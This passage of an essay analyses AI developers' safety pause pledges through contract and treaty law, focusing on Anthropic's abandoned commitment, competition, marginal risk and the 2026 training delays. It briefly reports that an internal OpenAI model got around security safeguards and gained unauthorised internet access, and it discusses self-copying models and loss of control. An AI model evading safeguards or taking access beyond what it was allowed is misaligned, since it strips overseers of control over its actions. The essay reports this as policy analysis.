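Birmingham's *Breach of Contract, Damage Measures, and Economic Efficiency* (1970) was among the first economic analyses of breach. In *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle* (1977), Goetz and Scott described a contractual obligation as a duty to choose between performing and paying compensation. They argued that if the compensation matches the value of performance, the recipient gets the same benefit as from performance and the party who pays does better. In *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980), Shavell added that people can't write a term for every eventuality, and that the right measure of damages leads them to act roughly as a complete contract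 would have required.

The bluntest defense of Holmes is Richard Posner's *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* (2009), which treats a contract as an option to perform or pay damages. On this view, someone who pays has kept the promise he really made, even if he failed to deliver only because another customer offered him more money.

### A worked example

A seller promises goods to a buyer for 100, payable on delivery. The buyer values them at 130 and so expects to gain 30. Before delivery, a second buyer offers 180 for them.

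If the seller breaches, it collects 180 from the newcomer and pays the buyer 30 in expectation damages, which leave the buyer as well off as performance would have. The seller keeps 150 instead of 100, and the newcomer gets goods it values more than the buyer does. If the newcomer had offered only 120, breaching would have left the seller with 90, so it would have performed.

The same reasoning works for any figures. Let *v* be the value of the goods to the buyer, *p* the agreed price and *w* the newcomer's offer. The seller receives *p* if it performs and *w* − (*v* − *p*) if it breaches. The second amount is larger exactly when *w* is greater than *v*. So whatever the agreed price, a seller that thinks only of its own profit will breach only when someone else will pay more than the goods are worth to the buyer.

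Other levels of damages spoil this result, as the table shows.

| Damages for breach | Seller keeps, if it accepts 120 | Seller keeps, if it accepts 180 | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 180 | Breaches in both cases |
| 30 | 90 | 150 | Breaches only for 180 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | Performs in both cases |

If the seller owes no damages for breach, it takes the offer of 120, gaining 20 while the buyer loses 30. If it owes damages of 100, it turns down even the offer of 180, and the goods go to the buyer although they are worth more to the newcomer.

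The seller gains 50 by breaching for 180, and the usual rule lets it keep all of that. Goetz and Scott point out that efficiency doesn't require this. The seller needs only enough of the gain to make breaching worthwhile, so a rule that gave the buyer 49 of the 50 would lead to the same sale. How to divide the gain is a question of fairness, which the formula doesn't settle.

### Is it enough to pay?

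In *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*, Daniel Friedmann (1989) objects that a contract entitles the buyer to performance, not merely to its cash value. By the example's arithmetic, a neighbour could equally take a bicycle worth 130 to its owner, sell it for 180 and give the owner 130. Holmes had made a similar comparison between someone who takes property under a statute that allows it and someone who takes it wrongfully and can't return it. He observed that each has to pay the property's fair value and no more. Most owners would still see a difference between the two takings, though Holmes's bad man does not.

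Posner agrees that the law should sometimes make people negotiate for something before taking it. A court can take a copyright infringer's profits, so that he gains nothing by failing to ask for a licence. But a seller who wants to get out of a contract can bargain only with the buyer. In the example, the buyer would accept any payment above 30 to release the seller, and the seller would pay anything up to 80. Each would push for more of the difference, and if the talks failed, the goods would go to the person who values them less.

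The contracts scholar Ian Macneil attacked this comparison in 1982. Negotiating a release costs something, but so does a breach, after which the two sides may argue over damages, hire lawyers and stop doing business with each other. Which route costs less depends on facts that the theory doesn't include. A public pledge makes both routes difficult, because a developer can't negotiate with everyone its pledge protects, or find and pay them all.

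The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects to the reasons people give for the law, though she doesn't think the law must enforce morality directly. In *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?*, Shiffrin (2009) argues that because citizens of a democracy help make its laws, they can't consistently accept a justification that approves of breach while also reasoning as moral people, who sometimes have to condemn it. She first made a version of this argument in 2007. Liam Murphy replied in *Contract and Promise* that he did not see why a conflict between ethics and the law should matter in the way she supposed. Charles Fried, in *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, denied that the law departs from the morality of promising when it awards money instead of ordering performance.

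Shavell's answer to Shiffrin is more useful for judging pledges because it gives a test of when breach is wrong. In *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral*, Shavell (2009) imagines a company that agrees to clear snow from a driveway and then has its equipment stolen. If the contract has terms covering theft, the company must follow them. If not, the test is what the two sides would have agreed to had they discussed theft.

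He argues that the company and the customer would have required the snow to be cleared only if clearing it cost the company less than the work was worth to the customer. Suppose clearing it would cost $300 and the customer values a clear drive at $100. Both would prefer a contract in which the company leaves the snow and pays her $110, because she gains $10 and the company saves $190.

If the company pays full damages, we can apply the test without knowing its costs. Suppose the work was worth $200 to the customer and the company pays her $200 rather than do it. The work must have cost more than $200, so a complete contract would have excused the company, and its breach is not immoral. But if a court would award only $50, the company might breach to avoid a cost of $60, even though a complete contract would have required it to do the work. Shavell believes that real damages usually fall short,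 because courts neglect losses that are hard to measure and don't reimburse legal costs. He concludes that breach will often be morally suspect in practice, and more so the less the promisor pays.

Shiffrin doubts that the parties would have agreed to such a contract, and she doubts that an imaginary contract is a good moral standard. She also thinks keeping one's word has some value in itself, which Shavell's calculation leaves out.

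Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz (2011) avoid much of this dispute by describing the promise differently. They argue that when sophisticated firms make a contract, the seller promises either to deliver the goods or to pay what delivery would have been worth, and the price reflects that choice. A seller who pays has not wronged anyone, because payment was one of the two things it promised. This describes many commercial deals well, but not Anthropic's 2023 policy, which promised a pause and mentioned no payment the company could make instead.

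### How people judge a deliberate breach

Posner sees nothing especially bad about a deliberate breach. He thinks an involuntary one is often worse, since the promisor has probably misjudged what it could do, whereas someone who breaches efficiently puts resources to better use. Most people seem to think a deliberate breach is worse.

In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) used web questionnaires to ask people about the legal, financial and moral implications of broken contracts. The answers depended heavily on what respondents thought the breaker intended. In another study, respondents were less punitive when they set the damages in advance than when they set them after the breach. In a third, they were harsher toward someone who deliberately broke a contract than toward someone who caused an identical loss through a negligent accident.

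This evidence shows what people believe, not whether they are right, and the respondents were not judging AI companies. But a developer that breaks a pledge after calculating that it is worthwhile should expect people to think the calculation makes the breach worse rather than excusing it. The finding about timing also gives developers a reason to settle, when they make a pledge, what they would owe for breaking it, before anyone is angry with them.

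### When the developer pays nothing

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Releasing it now would earn the developer $2 billion and add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. All figures for this developer are invented. The expected cost is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. The 0.1% excludes any risk that rivals would have created anyway.

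The developer would gain $2 billion by breaking the pledge and expects others to lose $10 billion, so the breach is inefficient. If it had to pay that $10 billion, it would keep the pledge. Since it pays nothing, it is $2 billion better off breaking it, like the seller who owes no damages and accepts 120 for goods worth 130 to the buyer.

A defender of the release could fairly reply that customers benefit too. If they gained another $9 billion, the total benefit would be $11 billion, and the winners could in principle compensate everyone at risk and have something left. But the sale in the earlier example was attractive because the seller actually compensated the buyer, so nobody lost. A release that helps some people at the expense of others is much harder to defend, especially if the developer had promised those others that it would not happen.

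The calculation is also very sensitive to the estimate of risk. At an added risk of 0.02%, the expected loss would equal the developer's own gain. If its staff estimated the added risk at 0.01%, they could call the release efficient without counting any benefit to customers. Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and telling 0.01% from 0.1% is surely harder. When a seller must pay damages, a court can check its estimate of the buyer's loss, but a developer that pays no damages is left to check its own estimate.

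Compensation would be difficult even if the developer wanted to pay it, since a payment to one government would not reach the people at risk elsewhere. Posner does not extend his defence of contract breakers to accident law, which deals with harm to strangers. His example there is someone who keeps a lion in his backyard to ward off intruders. If the lion escapes and mauls somebody, keeping it may not have been worth the risk, even if the owner took every precaution.

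Damages can't compensate people who have died, and a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer has $500 billion in assets and the law makes it pay for any catastrophe it causes. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, its expected payment is at most $500 million, so it would still release the model to earn $2 billion. This liability would stop it only if it had more than $2 trillion to lose.

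Before any catastrophe, each person's claim would be too small to be worth suing over. The expected loss of $10 billion comes to about $1.25 for each person alive. Shavell calculates that a lawsuit needing only 20 hours of a lawyer's time, at $250 an hour, costs $5,000, so nobody can credibly threaten to sue over a smaller loss.

Posner himself accepts that when damages are unavailable, a court may order the promisor to perform. Otherwise the promise would be one of "performance or nothing", and he thinks no promisee would have agreed to that. Similarly, a promise to pause or else owe nothing would hardly have reassured the recruits and officials who took Anthropic's commitment seriously, even if the public gave nothing for the pledge and was in no position to demand better terms. If we read a pause commitment as Posner reads a contract without damages, the developer can't choose to pay instead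 of pausing.

Holmes's account of contract doesn't justify breaking a pledge either. He described legal duty from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what courts will do to him. If no court will enforce a pledge, it creates no legal duty that the developer could escape by paying damages. Any remaining duty is moral, and Holmes deliberately left morality out of his account.

Shavell's test is slightly more favorable to breaking the pledge. Anthropic's pledge explicitly covered its main contingency, a model that outpaced its safeguards, and on Shavell's account an explicit term settles the matter. But the company might argue that the pledge did not address what to do if governments failed to act and no single company could achieve the safeguards. We would then have to work out what a complete pledge would have required. Because Anthropic paid no damages, we could not infer this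 from its choice, and would have to compare the cost of a pause with its value to the people it protected. On the invented figures, a complete pledge would still require a pause, but it might not if the pause lasted for years and barely reduced the danger.

### Weak remedies between states

States also break their promises without paying full damages, and some scholars think this can be good. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argue in *Efficient Breach of International Law* (2011) that a state that breaks a rule should ideally bear the costs it imposes on other nations but face no further punishment. They think the limited remedies in international law are broadly consistent with this principle. World Trade Organization rules, for example, let an injured member withdraw trade concessions only up to the level of the harm it suffered.

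Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, explains that the right remedy depends on its purpose. Expectation damages are enough if the aim is to permit efficient breaches. A remedy meant to deter every breach has to take away the whole gain, plus an amount to account for the chance that the breach goes undetected.

The efficient rule can also fail when a breach might go undetected. If the seller in the first example has only a 50% chance of having to pay the buyer 30, its expected damages fall to 15. It will then accept the newcomer's 120, because it expects to keep 105 instead of 100. Some safety pledges, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power, are very hard for outsiders to check.

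The international comparison supports developers less than it first seems to, because a state that breaks a trade rule faces retaliation even if it escapes full damages, while a developer mainly risks its reputation. The prospect of losing reputation can influence the developer's choice even though the public receives nothing, since efficiency requires only that the promisor face the cost of its breach. But nothing keeps the reputational loss in proportion to the harm. In the example, the loss would have to exceed $2 billion to stop the release, and customers who want the new model may not punish the developer at all.

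Posner and Sykes also consider whether breaches help improve the rules. States may be stuck with an outdated treaty because they can't all agree to change it. Anthropic's board could amend its policy on its own, so the company did not need to break a bad rule to replace it.

### Bonds and insurance

A developer could repair part of the argument by putting up a bond, a sum that it deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the pledge. It would lose the money at the time of the breach, whether or not a catastrophe followed, so it could not avoid paying by going bankrupt later. In the example, the bond should be $10 billion, the expected cost to everyone else, so that the developer would break its pledge only for a larger gain. A bond of $1 billion would achieve little, because the developer could forfeit it and still be $1 billion ahead.

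Goetz and Scott describe medieval bonds of this kind, in which debtors promised under seal to pay double what they owed. English courts began to relieve debtors of such penalties in the fifteenth century. Courts now enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable forecast of the loss and is not really meant to frighten the promisor into performing. Goetz and Scott think judges should enforce these agreements if both sides bargained fairly. When a loss is uncertain or hard to prove, an agreed sum may be the promisee's best way to insure against it.

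Their argument suits safety pledges well, since few losses are harder to prove than a small added chance of catastrophe. But a developer that wanted its money back could argue that the $10 billion was set to deter a breach rather than to estimate the loss, and it would be hard to show a judge that 0.1% was a reasonable estimate. An independent trustee who already held the money would at least be in a stronger position than a promisee who had to sue for it.

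A bond may also change what people think the developer promised. In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2010) argues from a psychological experiment that people distinguish damages imposed by a court from damages written into the contract. When the parties have set the sum themselves, one of them can breach and pay it without seeming to go back on their agreement. That is helpful in a sale, but in a safety pledge it might lead a developer's staff to regard $10 billion as the price of a release, just when the sum has turned out to be too low. The pledge could guard against this by stating that forfeiting the bond does not end the duty to pause.

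Liability insurance would make the developer pay for the risk before it released anything. An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion would charge a premium of at least $10 billion, the expected loss. It would also have a reason to inspect the safeguards and offer a discount for better ones.

But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. If the policy covered losses up to $100 billion, the expected payout would be $100 million, and a premium near that would not discourage a developer that stood to earn $2 billion. Insurers also like to calculate their risks precisely, which Posner gives as the reason firms can rarely buy insurance against a broken contract. He mentions the near collapse of AIG, which had sold insurance against default on a huge scale. Insurance is more promising for smaller, more frequent harms, where the insurer has past claims to learn from and enough money to pay.

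Neither a bond nor an insurance policy resolves Friedmann's objection. Paying everyone $1.25 in advance would not mean they had agreed to sell their protection at that price, and some would have refused any offer.

### Substitute safety measures

A developer could also compensate people in kind. If a seller can't supply the goods it promised, the buyer may prefer equally good ones from another supplier to money. Similarly, a developer that will not pause could reduce the danger in some other way. The people the pledge was meant to protect would then get the safety they were promised, and the developer would not have to find them or put a price on their lives.

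A substitute for the promised pause has to be worth as much to the public as the pause itself. Suppose new monitoring would cut the added risk of the release from 0.1% to 0.01%. The expected cost would fall to $1 billion, less than the developer's gain of $2 billion, so the release would be efficient. But the public would still be $1 billion worse off than with the pause. To make up the difference, the developer would have to reduce some other danger by the same amount, perhaps by paying to secure laboratories against the theft of dangerous pathogens.

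The developer also can't count anything it would have done anyway as a substitute. If it had already planned the monitoring, announcing it as a substitute gives the public nothing extra. The developer's own estimate of what the substitute is worth should carry little weight, because it gains from a generous estimate.

### Do Anthropic's Risk Reports count?

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the public's immediate loss was the assurance that the company would stop in future. Merely changing the policy does not oblige Anthropic to offer something worth a whole pause. Its reports may replace some of that assurance with regular estimates of how dangerous its models are, which the old policy did not provide in this form.

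But a report makes people safer only if someone acts on it, such as the board, a regulator or a customer. To continue the invented example, suppose there is a one in five chance that a report leads somebody to stop a release with an expected cost of $10 billion. The report is then worth $2 billion to the people at risk, which leaves them $8 billion worse off than they would be with the pause. If the chance were nine in ten, the report would come close to replacing the pause. But the policy gives nobody outside Anthropic the power to stop a release, and most reports don't require outside review.

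The reports would be more useful if Anthropic had promised to act on them, for example by not releasing a model whose estimated risk exceeded a stated figure. As the policy stands, a report can conclude that the remaining risk is serious and that the benefits justify it. Someone who had relied on the pause would get more information about the danger but no added protection from it.

The six-week delay that Anthropic later announced is closer to the kind of action it had promised, but it is much smaller, and the company did not offer it as compensation for abandoning the pledge. If a later model reaches the point where the old policy would have required a stop, Anthropic will owe the public much more than a six-week delay and a report.

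## Does competition release a developer from its pledge?

A developer that can't compensate others for breaking its pledge may still claim that its rivals have released it from the pledge. Anthropic gave competition as its main official reason for dropping the pause commitment, and every developer has rivals, so any of them could use the same excuse. But Anthropic argued that keeping the pledge could leave everyone less safe, not just that the company would lose customers.

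### Why a lone pause might backfire

Suppose several companies are about to build very dangerous systems and only one of them takes much care. If that company stops, the dangerous systems still arrive at about the same time, but they all come from careless companies. The careful company no longer has the most advanced models for its safety researchers to study, and officials and rivals have less reason to listen to it.

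In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley uses illustrative numbers to argue that stopping alone can be a bad bet for a careful company. It is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company moves quickly, and only 60% when anyone else does.

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for one way a leading company can make its rivals safer. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, so a company that falls behind would lose some of its influence.

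Karnofsky adds that a lone pause would probably fail as a warning. He expects a long period in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A company that stopped during that period would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also thinks the leader of a race is the most credible one to propose a draw. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in future, but he doubts anyone can specify the right conditions in advance.

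### A costly pledge and a self-defeating one

Imagine a household that promises to stop drawing from the village well during a drought, so that the well will last. It now has to buy water, but the expense doesn't excuse it from its promise. If the neighbours pump out every litre it leaves behind, its sacrifice is pointless. If it was also the only household that repaired the pump, and it has stopped doing so, its sacrifice may be making things worse. The household has a much better argument for release from its promise in these last two cases.

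Most of a pausing developer's losses would be commercial, such as revenue, customers and some of its investors' enthusiasm. Those losses don't defeat the pledge's purpose of making people safer, but losing the ability to do useful safety research could. A pausing developer could still study the models it already had, though, and its influence would fade only as its rivals pulled ahead. Competition is therefore a much better argument against a three-year pause than against a two-month one.

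The purpose of the pledge also matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's old policy as a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A race between developers does not defeat that purpose. Similarly, a doctor who promises not to sell an addictive drug can keep her promise even if the pharmacy next door sells it, because the promise is about her own conduct. Someone who cares only about the total number of addicts might still call her restraint pointless.

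Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk. That may well be a better aim, but Anthropic has given its promise a new purpose and found that the promise serves it badly. This is a weaker ground for release than finding that the promise no longer serves its original purpose.

### Was the race a change of circumstances?

A race was foreseeable to anyone who followed AI in 2023. When METR first described responsible scaling policies, it asked what would happen if the companies that adopted them slowed down while others rushed ahead. It suggested letting a developer continue in some such cases, if the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger and openly admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. By May 2025, Anthropic had also foreseen the problem and written an exception for it in its footnote about less careful rivals.

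Anthropic can more plausibly claim that governments surprised it. Karnofsky recalls that these policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. Still, a company that relies on future laws to make its promise bearable takes a political risk, and Anthropic could have made the pause conditional on those laws.

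Contract and treaty law also generally require a change in circumstances to have happened before it can excuse a party, but as late as July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky's reason for not waiting is practical, as he thinks that if Anthropic had dropped the commitment at the last moment, other developers would have concluded that they could scrap such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. That is a good reason to warn people early, but Anthropic could have given the warning in February by announcing what it would do if the situation arose, and still kept the pledge until it did.

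Anthropic may also have helped cause the race it complains of. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and says the company has tried to manage this tension for six years. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race toward both superintelligence and better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he finds even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

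After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

This doesn't prove that rivals moved faster because Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google had strong reasons to compete anyway, and Anthropic had never promised in its policy to build slowly. The treaty rule on changed circumstances would bar Anthropic's plea only if Anthropic had caused the change by breaking an obligation. Contract judges are stricter about trouble that a party brings on itself, and they would ask how much of the race Anthropic could have avoided. A developer that merely joined a race has a stronger case than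 one that set the pace, and Anthropic has done some of both.

### When a rival breaks its promise first

International law has a separate rule for breach by a treaty partner. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party to a two-party treaty materially breaches it, the other may invoke the breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a valid ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

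When a treaty has many parties, the others can respond to a breach by unanimously agreeing to end or suspend it. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament is the standard example, because if one state rearms, the others can't safely stay disarmed, and they can't rearm against that state alone.

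An AI race resembles an arms race, which makes this rule attractive, but Anthropic's rivals had promised it nothing in return for its pause commitment. A rival that trained a dangerous model would therefore not be breaking any promise to Anthropic.

The Seoul commitments are a little closer to a disarmament treaty, because 16 organisations made parallel promises at the same summit. If one trained a model despite risks it had called intolerable, another could argue that its own promise no longer made sense. But the signatories did not make their promises conditional on one another's performance, and a developer that never signed cannot breach them. A signatory would also have to point to a breach. In its policy, Anthropic predicts that others may go ahead without strong safeguards, but it does not accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

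Article 60 also has an exception that counts against developers. A state can't use another's breach to suspend a humanitarian treaty's protections for people, especially its bans on reprisals. It may not mistreat prisoners because its enemy does, since the prisoners would suffer for someone else's breach. A safety pledge likewise protects the public rather than rival companies, so one company's endangering people does not obviously cancel what another company owes them.

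### How much does one more release add?

A developer may accept that its model is dangerous but argue that its marginal risk is small. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its systems are "relatively lower" in light of the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. The phrase "relatively lower" can mean two different things.

It could mean that the developer is responsible for only a small share of the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals create a 1% chance of catastrophe and one more release would add an independent 0.1% chance. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 0.99 × 0.999, or 98.901%, so the total risk is 1.099%.

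The release accounts for only about 9% of that total, but it still raises the risk by 0.099 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if there were no rivals. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the rivals reduce the expected cost of this release from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. A developer that wouldn't impose an expected cost of $10 billion on the public has hardly any more reason to impose one of $9.9 billion.

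Every developer can also make the same argument. If 11 developers each create an independent 0.1% risk, the total is about 1.09%, and each can truthfully say that more than 90% of the danger would remain without it. If 110 developers each create a 0.01% risk, the total is almost the same, but each can say that more than 99% would remain. The excuse becomes stronger as more developers use it, although the public is no safer.

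"Relatively lower" could also mean that much of the harm would happen anyway. A terrorist who can't get help from one model may use a rival developer's model instead. If four-fifths of the release's 0.1% risk came from people who would otherwise do the same damage with another model, the release would add only about 0.02%. This is a much better argument, but it applies mainly to misuse, and only when a rival's model is about as capable and no better protected. It doesn't apply to the danger that a developer will lose control of its own model, since that model can cause a separate disaster.

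Anthropic's main argument depends on something else again, which is how its decision affects its rivals. The table shows how much this matters.

| What happens | Risk from rivals | Risk from the release | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses and rivals carry on as before | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| It releases and rivals carry on as before | 1% | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| It pauses and, without its influence, rivals become less careful | 1.2% | 0 | 1.2% |
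| It releases and rivals hurry to catch up | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.299% |

If pausing would raise the rivals' risk to 1.2% and releasing would leave it at 1%, the developer makes people safer by releasing. This holds only if its influence reduces the danger from everyone else by at least about a tenth. If releasing makes the rivals hurry instead, the release does roughly three times the harm the developer would estimate from its own model alone. Amodei describes both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

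Anthropic does at least promise to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Readers could then see both figures, but they couldn't work out from the absolute risk how rivals would have responded to a pause.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-company version, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer holding back together to racing each other. If this description is right, the companies have a reason to seek an enforceable agreement. A promise to pause if the other company does would be more useful than giving up on pauses.

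Karnofsky thinks the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit today's AI industry, because some companies would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. That may be true, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a rival that paused alone. To show that the comparison fails, he would need to show that these companies would rather race than have everyone pause. He may believe that too, but he doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check.

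Some evidence suggests that at least one rival would accept limits. On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Neither proposal binds OpenAI, and other companies may disagree.

Critics also object that AI companies treat a lack of political will as something outside their control. One commenter on LessWrong wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, since the leaders of frontier companies influence what politicians consider realistic. On this view, Anthropic can't cite the absence of regulation as an outside event if its own chief executive has told people that a pause won't work. Another commenter replied that the new policy was an attempt to build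 support for regulation by publishing risks and the safeguards the whole industry would need.

Anthropic has since done more of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by mid-January, and Amodei's November essay proposed laws to limit that speed. The critics' complaint is therefore stronger against Anthropic's earlier conduct than against what it has done recently, though Amodei still opposes a pause.

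Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. His answer would help show how much of his case depends on competition. Only one of his reasons against a pause, the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, depends on a rival. If he would reject even a pause that bound everyone, because of AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, then competition isn't what keeps Anthropic from honoring its old pledge.

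### The delays of 2026

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. By the end of the year, the two best-known companies had each slowed down in some way, though neither did so because an old pause commitment required it.

Lotz reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

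Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes from the November essay, Amodei says the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. WPXI adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay came nine months after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, and is close to what that commitment was meant to achieve.

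The company may have had a longer delay that year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic's delay was probably real, though its exact length rests on the company's word. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day that training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its usual cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling its shares to the public, is better evidence. Tech Trenches reports that the prospectus mentioned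 a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Scripps News reports that Amodei called setbacks in launching models "costly delays", but also that the company had kept releasing updates to its top models in recent months. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed. The rise doesn't show that they valued the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

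So a leading developer can withstand some voluntary delay, and claims that competition makes restraint impossible now look too strong. But the evidence comes from an unusual autumn when OpenAI had also slowed down, so Anthropic was not stopping alone.

These delays also do not show that a developer could pause for long without losing its lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half that lead. A year-long pause would eliminate it, and probably Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers as well.

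Anthropic's plans suggest how much it thinks a developer can do without its rivals. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference illustrates the collective-action argument that a company will do more if the law makes its rivals do the same, though Anthropic was still willing to wait 14 days alone.

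Competition may therefore have given Anthropic a reason to limit how long it would pause, but not to drop the commitment. The company could have promised to stop for at least six weeks whenever its safeguards fell short, and to publish its reasons if it resumed without adequate ones. Instead, it kept the choice for itself, saying in its current policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its formal commitments don't cover. It chose to delay in the autumn of 2026, but in a closer race it could choose not to without breaking any promise.

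## Do new capabilities or new evidence release a developer from its pledge?

Some of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause commitment would apply even to a developer with no close rivals. Karnofsky thinks running the policy exposed flaws in its design. A developer might learn that a threshold measures the wrong ability, that nobody can build a promised safeguard in time, that tests cannot determine how dangerous a model is, or that the pledge no longer serves its purpose. These discoveries justify different changes. For instance, a developer with a faulty threshold needs to replace it, which is a much smaller change than ending the pledge.

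### A threshold that measured the wrong thing

Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test it further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer have to apply them. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that abilities at this level did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

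That is a good reason to move a threshold, because a model that can copy itself to a rented server may be unable to do much harm once it gets there. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because it feared that rapid advances could outpace its ability to assess new risks.

But Anthropic did not name any experiment that had changed its mind, and it loosened other requirements at the same time. It extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin between its tests and the danger point.

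### A safeguard that nobody could build in time

Karnofsky's example of an unachievable safeguard is ASL-4, which people generally took to mean protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would need this protection within two years. He thought the company couldn't achieve it that soon without a long pause or something close to it.

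RAND's statement that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible" supports Karnofsky less than it seems to, because ASL-4 security corresponded to Level 4, and the statement leaves open whether Anthropic could have achieved Level 4. The claim about two years rests on Karnofsky's own judgment, which is well informed but hard for outsiders to check.

Even if he is right, Anthropic had promised to have the safeguards or stop, not to reach ASL-4 by a certain date, and it could still stop. Similarly, the owners of the *Super Servant Two* could not use its loss as an excuse while they had another barge. Karnofsky had also foreseen the difficulty. He writes that when he first promoted these policies, he thought nobody could protect weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He assumed that companies would object to impossible targets and that people would eventually work something out.

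Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 suggests that a developer can get closer to such a target with time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. These steps don't show that its weights are safe from a determined state, but a company that delays training can assign skilled people to its safeguards, and the old commitment would have given Anthropic a strong reason to do so.

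### Tests that could not settle the question

METR's original idea was that a developer would find out when its models became dangerous and could then raise the alarm. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because it assumed a single line that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for governments to act. He instead expects a wide "grey zone", in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

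His example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. More than nine months later, even the long laboratory trial had not settled the question.

The example also shows that a pledge can work when the evidence about a model's risk is unclear. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. It could no longer make that argument for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards. The rule put the burden of proof on the company, so Anthropic could follow it without knowing how dangerous the model was.

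At the ASL-4 thresholds, the same rule would have required a pause. Karnofsky objects that a lone pause would look alarmist, but that affects the pause's influence on other people and doesn't make the company less able to keep its promise. People who might die in a catastrophe could reasonably want a developer to stop when it can't tell whether its model is safe. A developer can also plan for ambiguity, much as Hungary's treaty left room for new knowledge about the environment.

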